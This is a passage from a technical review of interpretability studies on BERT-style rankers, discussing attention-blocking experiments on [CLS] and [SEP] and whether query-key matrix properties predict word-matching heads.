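Attention to [SEP] appears to transfer nothing necessary for ranking, which is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for it in BERT. Blocking attention in one direction between the query and the document also made no significant difference. Matching may still be important, because attention in the other direction can carry the signal. A stronger test would block both directions while letting each text attend to itself.

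[CLS] is also mostly inactive until late in the model. In the 2026 study, Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from attending to anything in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. Performance held up until the block reached the last few layers, especially in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base. They also applied the final classifier to the hidden state of [CLS] after each layer. Its output began to separate relevant from irrelevant documents at around layer 3 in MonoBERT-base, compared with layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large. For MonoBERT-base, this conflicts with the result of blocking attention.

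These experiments leak information from the blocked tokens, as Vast and colleagues acknowledge. They set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weights still depend on the blocked tokens. For example, the weight that [CLS] gives itself depends on its attention scores for the other tokens. When [CLS] could attend only to itself in every layer, MiniLM still kept about 80% of its performance, while a random ranking would keep about a third.

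When they raised that weight from 0 to 1 by hand, MiniLM's predicted relevance rose almost steadily. They infer that MiniLM treats a document as relevant by default and lowers its score when there are signs that it isn't. But the experiment used only one search query and one unrelated document. In a linear score, adding 2 for a match gives the same result as starting 2 higher and subtracting 2 when there is no match, so this reading doesn't conflict with the BM25-like account.

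### Can the query-key matrix explain the matching?

In an appendix, Vast and colleagues test whether a head's weights predict that it will match words between the two texts. They write the hidden state of a search query token as $\bar q + x_i + a_i$ and that of a document token as $\bar d + y_j + b_j$. The vectors $\bar q$ and $\bar d$ are the averages for search queries and documents. The vectors $x_i$ and $y_j$ represent the word and its meaning, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are whatever remains. With M as the query-key matrix, the attention score becomes

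$$\bar q M \bar d^T + x_i M y_j^T + \varepsilon$$

where they assume that the leftover terms $\varepsilon$ are close to zero. A matching head should then have two properties. The shared parts should make tokens favor the other text over their own, and the score should be higher when $x_i$ and $y_j$ are alike.

For the second property, they measure how closely M's paired singular vectors align, weighting each pair by its singular value. This sum is the trace of M, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. It is also larger for heads with larger weights, unlike the average that Pan and colleagues used.

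Their measure of the first property is

$$\bar q M \bar d^T - \bar d M \bar d^T$$

M, as the 2026 paper defines it, compares the scores that two different tokens have with the document, but the softmax never compares those scores. Suppose an average search query token has a score of 5 with its own text and 3 with the document, while an average document token has a score of 1 with its own text and 0 with the search query. Both tokens score higher with their own text, but M is 3 − 1 = 2, which suggests the opposite.

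The 2025 workshop paper uses the same formula but defines the matrix in the reverse order, with the key weights first. The formula then compares a document token's score for the search query with its score for its own text, which is the right comparison for document tokens. The newer plots keep the older symbol for the matrix, so they may show this version.

Most of the important matching heads tended to favor the other text and had singular vectors that were more closely aligned than those of other heads. Some matching heads did not fit this pattern, and Vast and colleagues say that the hypothesis needs more work. They don't name these exceptions, which appear only as points outside the upper right of their scatterplots.

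Some heads that don't fit the hypothesis may match different words. A head that links "doctor" to "hospital" may pair two different directions in the hidden states, which would give it a low trace however well it matched. The neglected terms could also matter, since one of them, $\bar q M y_j^T$, can raise every search query token's scores for the same document words, such as rare ones, and the query bias can have a similar effect. Calculating each term for the heads that don't fit would show which part of the hypothesis fails.
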